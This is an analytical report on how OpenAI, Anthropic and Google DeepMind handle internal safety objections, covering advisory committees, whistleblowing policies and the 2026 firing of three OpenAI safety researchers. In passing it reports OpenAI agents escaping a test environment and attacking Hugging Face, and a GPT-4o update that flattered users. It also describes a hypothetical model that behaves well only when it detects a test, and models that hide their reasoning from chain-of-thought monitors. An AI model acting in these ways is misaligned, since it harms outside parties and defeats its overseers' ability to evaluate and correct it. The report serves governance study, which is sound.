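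Critics of the restructuring disagree about how much the SSC is worth. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal, partly because of the SSC's power to halt releases. Nathan Calvin told Fortune (2025) that the commitments could be "a really big deal" or just words on paper, depending on whether board members took them seriously. Outsiders have little evidence to settle the question. In November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

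Much less is public about a third body, the Mission Advisory Council. In October 2026, three dismissed safety researchers addressed a letter to the council, the SSC and the SAG. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes all three bodies as responsible for safety oversight. But neither the 2025 decision-making rules nor the memorandum with California gives the council a role, so it has no documented power to answer an objection or stop a release. The council is distinct from OpenAI's mission alignment team, which the company had disbanded by early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

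### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic has no direct equivalent of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models and makes sure the policy has enough resources. An employee who objects to an upcoming launch would naturally go to the RSO, who may already have approved it.

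Specialists draft each of Anthropic's Risk Reports, and the company asks for internal feedback on weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the feedback with the draft and decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Anthropic's policy gives internal critics a documented way to reach the directors, which dissenting members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lack. However, the policy does not require anyone to answer the critics, and it does not specify whether the directors see the original feedback or a summary. The directors also normally receive the feedback after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have decided.

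The order changes when Anthropic's decision to go ahead gives "a major role" to marginal risk, the argument that its models add little danger because rivals' models already pose the same danger. The board and the trust must then both approve the report, so either can block the decision. If Anthropic uses this argument after concluding that AI systems across the industry pose a high risk, it must also compare its safeguards with its rivals', explain the benefits of continuing and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation.

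The policy does not say who decides whether marginal risk plays a major role. If the chief executive and the RSO decide, they can avoid the extra approvals by describing its role as minor. An employee who thought they had done this would be disputing the meaning of the policy, which the RSO is responsible for interpreting.

In version 3.2, in April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and added a duty to brief it regularly. Trustees can use these reviews to test an internal objection without relying on the executives who rejected it. A review may come too late to affect the decision, because reviewers have 30 days to comment and can receive the report up to a week after the board and trust do. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review first.

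Outside these cases, the policy gives the trust no general power to stop a release. The trust has more influence over who sits on the board. Under Anthropic's 2023 design, trustees with no financial stake in the company would eventually choose a majority of the directors, though a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Version 3.4 of the policy predates Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, which brought in public shareholders with a financial interest in new releases.

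Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council may approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. A model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels can go on general release only after the appropriate body finds the safety case adequate. This seems closer to a veto than the SAG's advice, but the councils are part of the company whose product they review, and the framework includes no procedure for handling a member's dissent.

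### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. It said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. More than 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Altman was back within five days, and Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats on the board.

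The evidence is mixed on whether the crisis was a fight over safety, as people often describe it. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that Altman's dismissal arose from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Two months later Toner said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. As an example, the journalist Keach Hagey later reported that Altman had told directors a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one.

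In an October 2025 deposition for *Musk v. OpenAI*, co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Sutskever testified that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He kept the memo from Altman because he feared that Altman would make the discussions disappear.

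These accounts are compatible. The directors may have believed that they could not oversee safety if the chief executive misinformed them, even if they had no particular dangerous product in mind. A board learns about most safety disputes through management, so an executive who withholds information can weaken the board's powers without removing any of them.

The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last. It had told staff almost nothing that would help them judge the dismissal, and at least one person who signed the letter later changed their mind after learning more. Many employees also had money at stake in a planned share sale. The SSC would be asking less of staff by delaying a model than the old board did by removing their chief executive, but it would still need them to comply and would be in a stronger position if it could explain its reasons.

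The dismissal and reappointment started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that non-profit control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but its failure largely supports his point.

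Going straight to the board can also be risky for an employee. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, shared a memo about weak security with board members before the company dismissed him in 2024. By his account, which Zvi Mowshowitz relayed in *OpenAI #8*, the company told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him. OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. Whichever account is right, colleagues who heard Aschenbrenner's would have reason to hesitate before writing to a director.

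### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Committees also need people to produce the evidence they review. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, established the SAG and a dedicated Preparedness team, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. By April 2025 the company had spread that work across several teams.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Shortly before, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed the report and later added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety.

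The Financial Times had also reported that senior staff in existing teams took over the work, and OpenAI did not dispute that. The two accounts differ on whether this arrangement still counts as a Preparedness team. The 2025 framework's decision-making rules mention the SAG, leadership and the SSC but not a Preparedness team, so OpenAI could reorganise the work without amending the procedure.

There are good reasons to spread safety specialists across product teams. Specialists who sit with the engineers can spot problems earlier, and a central team's warnings may go unread. But a specialist may find it harder to tell the SAG that her own team's launch should wait. The head of safety can offset this by giving the specialists independence and comparing risks across fields. The person in that post had just changed, however. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed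 the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, among recent departures.

TNW reported that OpenAI slowed its next model in early August after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a critical threshold. Forlini, in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), reported a pause after the Hugging Face attack. So the company could still act on a warning after the reorganisation. But OpenAI had not said who decided to slow the model, so outsiders could not tell whether an objection had passed through the committees or an executive had acted alone.

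### Whether advice without a veto is worth having

The main argument for a body like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is that an executive who overrules it leaves a written record. If the chief executive goes ahead with a release against the group's advice, he cannot later say that nobody warned him. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can demand the record, and a court might obtain it after an accident. For example, Ilya Sutskever wrote a memo for a few directors, and a lawsuit made its accusations public two years later.

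A record of ignored advice can also change a company's practice. Before OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because automated tests and user trials looked good. The model flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI then published the testers' doubts, admitted that the launch was a mistake and promised to give such warnings more weight. That failure was mild and highly visible, but a record is much less useful if the first visible failure is a catastrophe.

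The opposing argument is that executives can use advisory bodies as cover, citing expert review when the experts agree with them and saying nothing when they do not. OpenAI's framework largely allows this, because the company promises to publish its reasons for major deployment decisions but not to say whether leadership followed the SAG's recommendation. Executives may also settle a dispute before any committee records it. Fortune (2024) reported that Murati often had to adjudicate between safety researchers and the commercial team. A decision made this way might leave directors nothing to review.

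On this evidence, the SAG is worth having, but its track record is too thin to support the strongest claims for it. It can restrain an executive who expects directors or a court to read its files. It does little for a dissenting member whose view the chair leaves out, or for the public, which cannot see when leadership rejects the group's advice. Without giving the SAG a veto, OpenAI could fix much of this by recording minority opinions, sending them automatically to the SSC and publishing how often leadership overrules the group. Publishing similar figures for the SSC would also help, because while its proceedings stay confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever used its veto.

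## Channels for reporting a concern from inside

An objection may not reach a committee if the manager who should pass it on is the person it concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a whistleblowing policy that gives staff another route. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger through a protected channel, either inside the organisation or to an outside authority. OpenAI published its policy after a scandal over the agreements it had asked departing employees to sign.

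### The exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, in which they promised not to criticise the company. Those who spoke out risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

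In early June, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter that became known as "A Right to Warn". Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, counted seven former and four current OpenAI employees among the signatories, along with one former and one current employee of Google DeepMind. Several of the current OpenAI staff signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, Kokotajlo said in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024). The letter asked AI companies to agree to four things:

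- not to make or enforce agreements that stop former employees from criticising them
- to create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators
- to support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who go public after the official channels have failed

According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*, the signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough. Those protections focus on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

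OpenAI largely met the first demand. In July 2024 it said it had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process, according to ZDNET's *OpenAI shares safety updates after whistleblower complaints, lawmaker demands*. By then whistleblowers had filed a complaint alleging that OpenAI prevented staff from warning the authorities and made them waive their right to federal whistleblower rewards. OpenAI denied ever trying to bar disclosures to regulators. It published its reporting policy that October, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

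OpenAI has done less about the other demands. It opened an anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024, before the letter, but reports go to company staff and not directly to the board. It has not accepted a general right to raise concerns publicly. OpenAI (2026) said that its confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

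### OpenAI's two tracks

In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page Raising Concerns Policy with a 13-page version (OpenAI, 2026). The policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from AI safety concerns. Misconduct is conduct that breaks the law or company policy, or endangers health and safety at work. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society.

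| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Fraud, harassment, intentional breach of an AI safety policy | Breach of the Preparedness Framework, weak safeguards, new risks from new capabilities |
| Where to report | A manager, Compliance, human resources, Legal, security investigators or the Integrity Line | Ordinary discussion first, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| Question for the reviewers | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
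| Method | An investigator collects documents and interviews people | Compliance consults experts in the subject, without a formal investigation |
| Timetable | Acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days, as a rule | None |
| Board committee that may hear of it | Audit Committee | Safety and Security Committee (SSC) |

Reviewers do not have to decide whether the model is dangerous. They can close a safety concern if they find that the appropriate people are making a business or policy decision, even if they share the reporter's worry. They can also escalate the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the SSC. Escalation gives the SSC a source of information besides the executives who approved a launch, but Compliance decides whether to escalate.

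There is a reasonable case for treating safety concerns differently, because experts disagree in good faith about how dangerous a model is and a compliance officer is poorly placed to overrule them. OpenAI tells staff that if a decision followed meaningful debate, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". But people who object to a decision about risk often complain that the right people had the information and chose badly.

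Staff can use the Integrity Line anonymously, and Compliance can ask them questions through it without learning who they are. OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would identify them. A report may still reveal who wrote it if only a few people could have known its contents.

OpenAI prohibits retaliation against anyone who reasonably believes that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. The ban covers subtle penalties such as isolating a colleague, but not "honest feedback or performance management". Someone who reports a concern and then gets a poor review would have to show that the review was retaliation.

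Staff may also go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling OpenAI first. The policy mentions the California attorney general's hotline, which takes reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues. The list of outside authorities does not include journalists or independent safety organisations. According to an appendix for the European Union, the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when the danger is imminent.

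The October 2024 policy (OpenAI, 2024) sent complaints about launches and other business decisions back to the teams responsible for them, so the new policy's Compliance review is an improvement for people who object to those decisions. But the new policy defines reportable misconduct more narrowly. The old list included any violation of a company policy on AI safety, while the new list includes only intentional violations, which makes it easier to treat a careless breach as a concern rather than as misconduct.

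### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its safety policy

Anthropic first published a policy on reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin-based non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, described it in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting tool. Other misconduct falls under separate policies that Anthropic had not made public.

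In the December version, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), Jared Kaplan at the time, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned the RSO. Anthropic also committed to monitoring compliance with the reporting policy and to internal and external reviews. AIWI had not seen another leading AI company make these commitments publicly.

Anthropic revised the policy internally in February 2026, the month it rewrote the RSP, and published the revision on 24 March. The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to make informal inquiries about possible violations. An employee who is unsure what a rule means can use an inquiry to ask about it without accusing a colleague of breaking it. How well inquiries work as a check depends on who answers them and whether the answers are recorded, and Anthropic's short announcement specifies neither.

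The channel is for breaches of the RSP, so each change to the RSP also changes what staff can report. Under version 2.2, an employee who saw Anthropic train a dangerous model without the required safeguards could have reported a broken promise. Version 3.0 dropped that promise, so the same conduct would usually not be a breach. The goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap also give employees little basis for a report, because the company says they are not hard commitments.

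### A skipped test under both policies

In the first section's hypothetical case, an engineer finds two days before a launch that her company trained a model further after testing it. She believes the company skipped a required evaluation.

At OpenAI, the handling of her report would depend on why the test is missing. She probably does not know, since the logs show that it is missing but are unlikely to show the reason. If a manager skipped the test on purpose, that is misconduct, and an investigator should collect the documents and interview those involved. If the team forgot, or believed the earlier test was enough, her report looks more like an AI safety concern. She can let Compliance choose the track, but the policy gives her no way to appeal if she thinks it has chosen wrongly.

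Two days also leaves her very little time. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, which could mean launch day. It sets no deadline for safety concerns, and neither kind of report suspends the release. Her best hope is that Compliance immediately takes the matter to the SSC, which can halt a launch, but Compliance is not required to do so.

At Anthropic, she could first ask informally whether the test on the earlier version counts. If the answer did not satisfy her and she thought the RSP required a new test, she could file a report. It would go to the RSO, who could act on it quickly but may already have approved the launch and would be interpreting the rule in dispute. The December policy sent reports about the RSO's conduct to the president, but an engineer looking at test logs may not know whether the RSO knew of the shortcut.

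OpenAI's Compliance team is less involved in the launch decision than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, but it also has less power over it. Neither company gives an employee with a concern someone to report to who is both independent of the launch and able to stop it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closest, but the employee has no guaranteed way to reach it.

### Dangers that break no rule

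Suppose instead that the company ran every required test on the final model, but none of them measured a problem the engineer noticed. The model behaves well when it appears to detect a test and less well otherwise. She has evidence that the results may be misleading, but no breach to report.

OpenAI's policy covers this. It lists emerging risks from new capabilities and gaps in the company's alignment work among its examples of safety concerns, and its ban on retaliation applies. Compliance could still close the review after finding that the launch team had discussed the behaviour and decided to proceed. The engineer would have been heard, but nobody would have to explain to her why the evidence was not enough to delay the launch.

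The policy Anthropic has published does not cover her concern, because she is not reporting noncompliance. Anthropic has told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, that its wider whistleblowing policy also covers credible safety concerns even when no specific policy has been violated. She may have a good internal route, then. But when AIWI reviewed Anthropic's publication in December 2025, outsiders could not read the wider policy to find out who would receive such a concern or what that person would have to do with it.

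The "Right to Warn" signatories described this gap, which matters especially in AI because companies are still finding out what their models can do. A safety framework lists the dangers its writers foresaw. An employee who discovers a new one may have little claim to a formal investigation, even if theirs is the most important objection in the company.

### How outside reviewers rate the policies

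AIWI assessed OpenAI's 2024 policy against the European Union's whistleblowing directive and the best-practice principles of Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. AIWI's reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, a professor of business ethics who helped lead work on the international standard for internal whistleblowing systems. AIWI gave OpenAI its findings and then checked the January 2026 policy against them. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AIWI, 2026) reports that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the assessment, so AIWI may not have caused the changes.

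The three critical improvements were the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for safety concerns, and the timetable. AIWI praised the timetable, but OpenAI sets those deadlines only for misconduct. AIWI also found no appeals process, no direct route to the SSC for a reporter who disagrees with the outcome, and no clear account of how independent Compliance is from Legal and the executives. It noted that the policy did not commit to some practices in California's AI transparency law, such as monthly updates for reporters, but acknowledged that OpenAI may follow them without writing them down.

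AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company's, but had few others to compare it with. AIWI still advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern internally. Most technology employees in the United States work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, and a promise in a company policy may not be enforceable in court.

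The Future of Life Institute compared more companies, relying heavily on what they said about themselves. In its November 2025 survey, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all claimed that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval, which was the strongest answer available. xAI said its policy explicitly covered only violations of law, while the other three said theirs also covered breaches of their safety frameworks. None of the four reported a policy with specific remedies for victims of retaliation, such as compensation or reinstatement.

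The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies on how well their whistleblowing policies dealt with AI safety in particular. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received nine out of ten, OpenAI seven, and the other five zero. OpenAI scored lower than the two leaders because its policy did not specifically protect people who report that the company has deceived regulators, outside evaluators or the public. However, it was the only one of the three whose full policy was public at the time, so the two higher scores rest on claims that were harder to check.

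The survey asked whether companies protect staff who disclose concerns to outsiders such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups. OpenAI chose the answer for full protection, but its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies. Anyone could check that answer against OpenAI's published policy and see that it overstated the protection. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's answers in this way.

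### What staff know and trust

AIWI has also surveyed employees of the leading AI companies. It sent anonymous survey links for each company through its own contacts, then opened the survey to other insiders with a public call. Its founder, Karl Koch, gave early results in an August 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. He said that 55% of respondents did not know about the whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have. Most had received no training on it. About half had little confidence that they could judge whether something they saw was a serious risk, and more than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. None was confident that the government would understand a report and act on it.

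These percentages come from people AIWI could reach who chose to reply, so they may not hold for AI company staff in general. People worried about safety may have been more likely to answer, though they would probably know more than their colleagues about how to report a problem. The survey also predates both companies' current policies. AIWI has since started another survey with Coventry University, and says it will screen out impostors by asking questions that only employees should be able to answer.

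Comments in AIWI's *AI Companies* help explain why staff might avoid an official channel they know about. One respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure, and another expected subtle consequences rather than dismissal. A former insider said managers automatically learned when someone attended training on internal whistleblowing. If that is true, the company was revealing people's interest in the channel to their managers before those people had reported anything.

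Figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, give some support to such fears. According to AIWI, 75% of the people behind successful SEC cases had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in the retaliation cases the SEC documented. Reporting internally first therefore does not guarantee protection from retaliation. The figures do not prove that internal reporting causes retaliation, because the two percentages describe different groups. Most people also report internally first, so most victims of retaliation would have done so even if it played no part in the retaliation.

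Staff will also judge a channel by what happens to colleagues who speak up. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI in autumn 2026 said their treatment was discouraging others, while OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Nathan Labenz, who hosted the interview with Koch, had a similar complaint, though he was not an employee. He tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, took his worries about the testing to the board and, by his account, lost his place in the programme for doing so. OpenAI's current policy appears to cover testers like him if they provide services to the company. Koch was unsure whether staff of outside evaluation organisations could use the companies' internal channels.

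### Companies that publish no full policy

In January 2026 AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not published their whistleblowing policies. Its December 2025 list had included the French developer Mistral. Some of these companies publish parts of their policies. Google, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that its public code of conduct served as its whistleblowing policy, but the institute did not count it as one. The institute also found no public policy from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, although Alibaba's code of ethics refers to whistleblower rules and bans retaliation.

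Google DeepMind's answers suggest that an unpublished policy can be better than a published one. The company reported deadlines for acknowledging, updating and resolving a case, and a right for staff to go to the board or outside the company if it misses them. OpenAI's published policy lets staff go to outside authorities at any time but gives them no right to take a case to the board. Because Google DeepMind's policy is unpublished, job candidates cannot compare the two, and a regulator would have to ask for it.

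Companies have little to lose by publishing these documents, which describe procedures and contain no technical secrets. But Koch told Transformer that an AI company, which he declined to name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to have them published. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not answer when Transformer asked whether they would publish theirs.

Even the published policies leave out how often staff use the channels and what happens to those who do. AIWI wants companies to release the number of reports, their outcomes and any complaints of retaliation. Anthropic has informally given some information on usage to METR, an outside evaluator, but AIWI compared the companies and found that none regularly published such figures. These figures would help employees decide whether to trust a channel, particularly if they included how many safety concerns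 reached the board and how many of the people who raised them still worked at the company a year later.

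## Confidentiality and the dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

OpenAI's reporting policy protects employees who take a safety concern to the company's Compliance team or to a government agency. It generally does not protect conversations with safety researchers at other organisations, although many OpenAI researchers work with them. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. The three say they were doing their jobs.

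### The argument over models that hide their reasoning

Many leading AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read it for signs that a model is planning something it should not. They could lose that ability by building models that do more of their reasoning without writing it out. In 2025, before they worked at OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that companies should preserve this ability. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

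The fullest account of what happened next is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In summer 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing new AI designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

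Korbak, by contrast, was dealing with Greenblatt because he was OpenAI's technical contact for a limited inquiry by METR. OpenAI allowed the inquiry after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, did not want outsiders to see the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. Korbak and Greenblatt communicated through OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

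### From a leak inquiry to three dismissals

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but said he also worried about a race towards models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak.

Security staff called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that Greenblatt was responsible for the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages with him. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

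A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

### The two accounts

The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, in posts and in interviews. OpenAI replied on 9 October with a statement and comments to reporters. The Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints the statement in full.

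| Point | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The leak to The Information | None of them was the source, and the article damaged their work on industry-wide limits | The statement of 9 October does not accuse them of this leak |
| Contact with outsiders | Korbak says talking to METR was his job; Balesni says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | They broke clear policies more than once, and not only in dealing with an outside evaluator |
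| Signal | Leaders cited disappearing messages as a reason, but these are ordinary security practice | Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the sole reason |
| An executive's email | Wang had access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not a problem |
| Reasons given | Nothing in writing and no details | The company generally keeps individual employment matters private |
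| Motive | The stated reasons were a pretext for punishing safety advocacy | The company does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns |

The accounts of Wang's case are especially hard to reconcile. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing the executive's email, but the company later said it had no problem with the access. It may have objected to something she did with the contents, but she says she shared nothing. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues also mention a rumour that someone had shared a board-level memo, and say that nobody at OpenAI raised it with them. OpenAI says its inquiry found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but has not said what the breach was.

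The researchers defend themselves by citing the norms of the time, while OpenAI cites its policies, and both could be right. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as misconduct, so the company had a written basis for objecting to Signal. But if staff commonly used Signal anyway, that rule alone would not explain why OpenAI dismissed these three. The disclosure rule is even less helpful, because it depends on what had been authorised. Balesni says he had permission, and according to the letter, OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face inquiry as it went along.

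### What outsiders cannot establish

OpenAI has not published the information it says the three researchers mishandled, nor has it named everyone who received it. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If no copies of the disappearing messages survive, OpenAI may be unable to prove what was in them, and the researchers cannot use them to clear themselves.

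Proof of a breach would not show why OpenAI dismissed the researchers either, since a company might overlook the same breach by a less troublesome employee. The best evidence of motive would be how OpenAI treated other people who used Signal or spoke to Greenblatt. OpenAI questioned other employees in the same inquiry, but the outcome of their cases is not public.

Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, emphasize that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI signed the White House accord, which included a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The timing is embarrassing for OpenAI but gives little evidence of why it dismissed the researchers, because it had inspected the phones before the signing. A better reason for suspicion is that all three had publicly voiced alarm about AI. But OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of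 such public comment. According to Mowshowitz, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

OpenAI's procedure is easier to judge than its motive. A company may say little to the public to keep employment matters private, but that doesn't explain why it would withhold details from the employees themselves. It might do so because it fears a lawsuit or needs to protect other people in the investigation. In its *Raising Concerns Policy*, OpenAI promises to handle misconduct reports fairly for both the complainant and the accused. It promises the complainant an update, but it does not promise the accused written findings or an appeal.

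### The letter's recommendations and what followed

The letter made three recommendations:

- OpenAI should keep its public promise to embed outside safety auditors, with the ongoing, "employee-like access" that Sam Altman had offered in September.
- It should preserve the ability to monitor its most advanced models, and not go ahead with developments that reduce it further.
- It should support open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders, and set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations.

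According to KJZZ, OpenAI told reporters that a research leader had written to staff that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. OpenAI was more guarded in its public statement, where it repeated the commitment to outside assessors and said that preserving monitorability required an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI. It did not promise to stop developments that reduce monitorability or to write the rules the researchers had requested. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI would have expressed support for the recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them, and called clear, good rules on outside contact a key early test.

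OpenAI does not appear to have published general rules of that kind. The closest equivalent is its terms for four outside organisations that it named on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo may suggest people for the approved list, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

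According to Apollo's summary of the terms, which appears in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

These terms give an approved employee clear permission to talk to a particular outsider about a particular subject, but they do very little for someone who is not on the list and has noticed something the company would rather keep quiet. She cannot approach the assessors in confidence, and she may not want OpenAI to learn that she tried. Korbak said the company was quietly walking back Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

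Transluce, another assessor, has a route to the board that OpenAI's own staff lack. Under the terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026), Transluce can take disputes about access and redactions directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its full findings. An employee's warning might reach the committee through Transluce even if Compliance chose not to escalate it. But only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale.

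No legal complaint by the three researchers appears to have become public. Congressman Greg Casar said he would send OpenAI a demand for transparency. California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November, but The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a lawsuit over attacks by OpenAI's agents, not the dismissals.

The researchers might struggle to bring a whistleblowing claim. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quoted, said California law generally protects people who disclose information to the government or inside their company, but not to private third parties or the press. He thought the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety groups, though he withheld judgment on whether the dismissals were right. On his reading, a claim would have a better chance if it rested on the concerns the three had raised internally.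 They would then have to show that OpenAI dismissed them because of those concerns and not because of their outside contacts.

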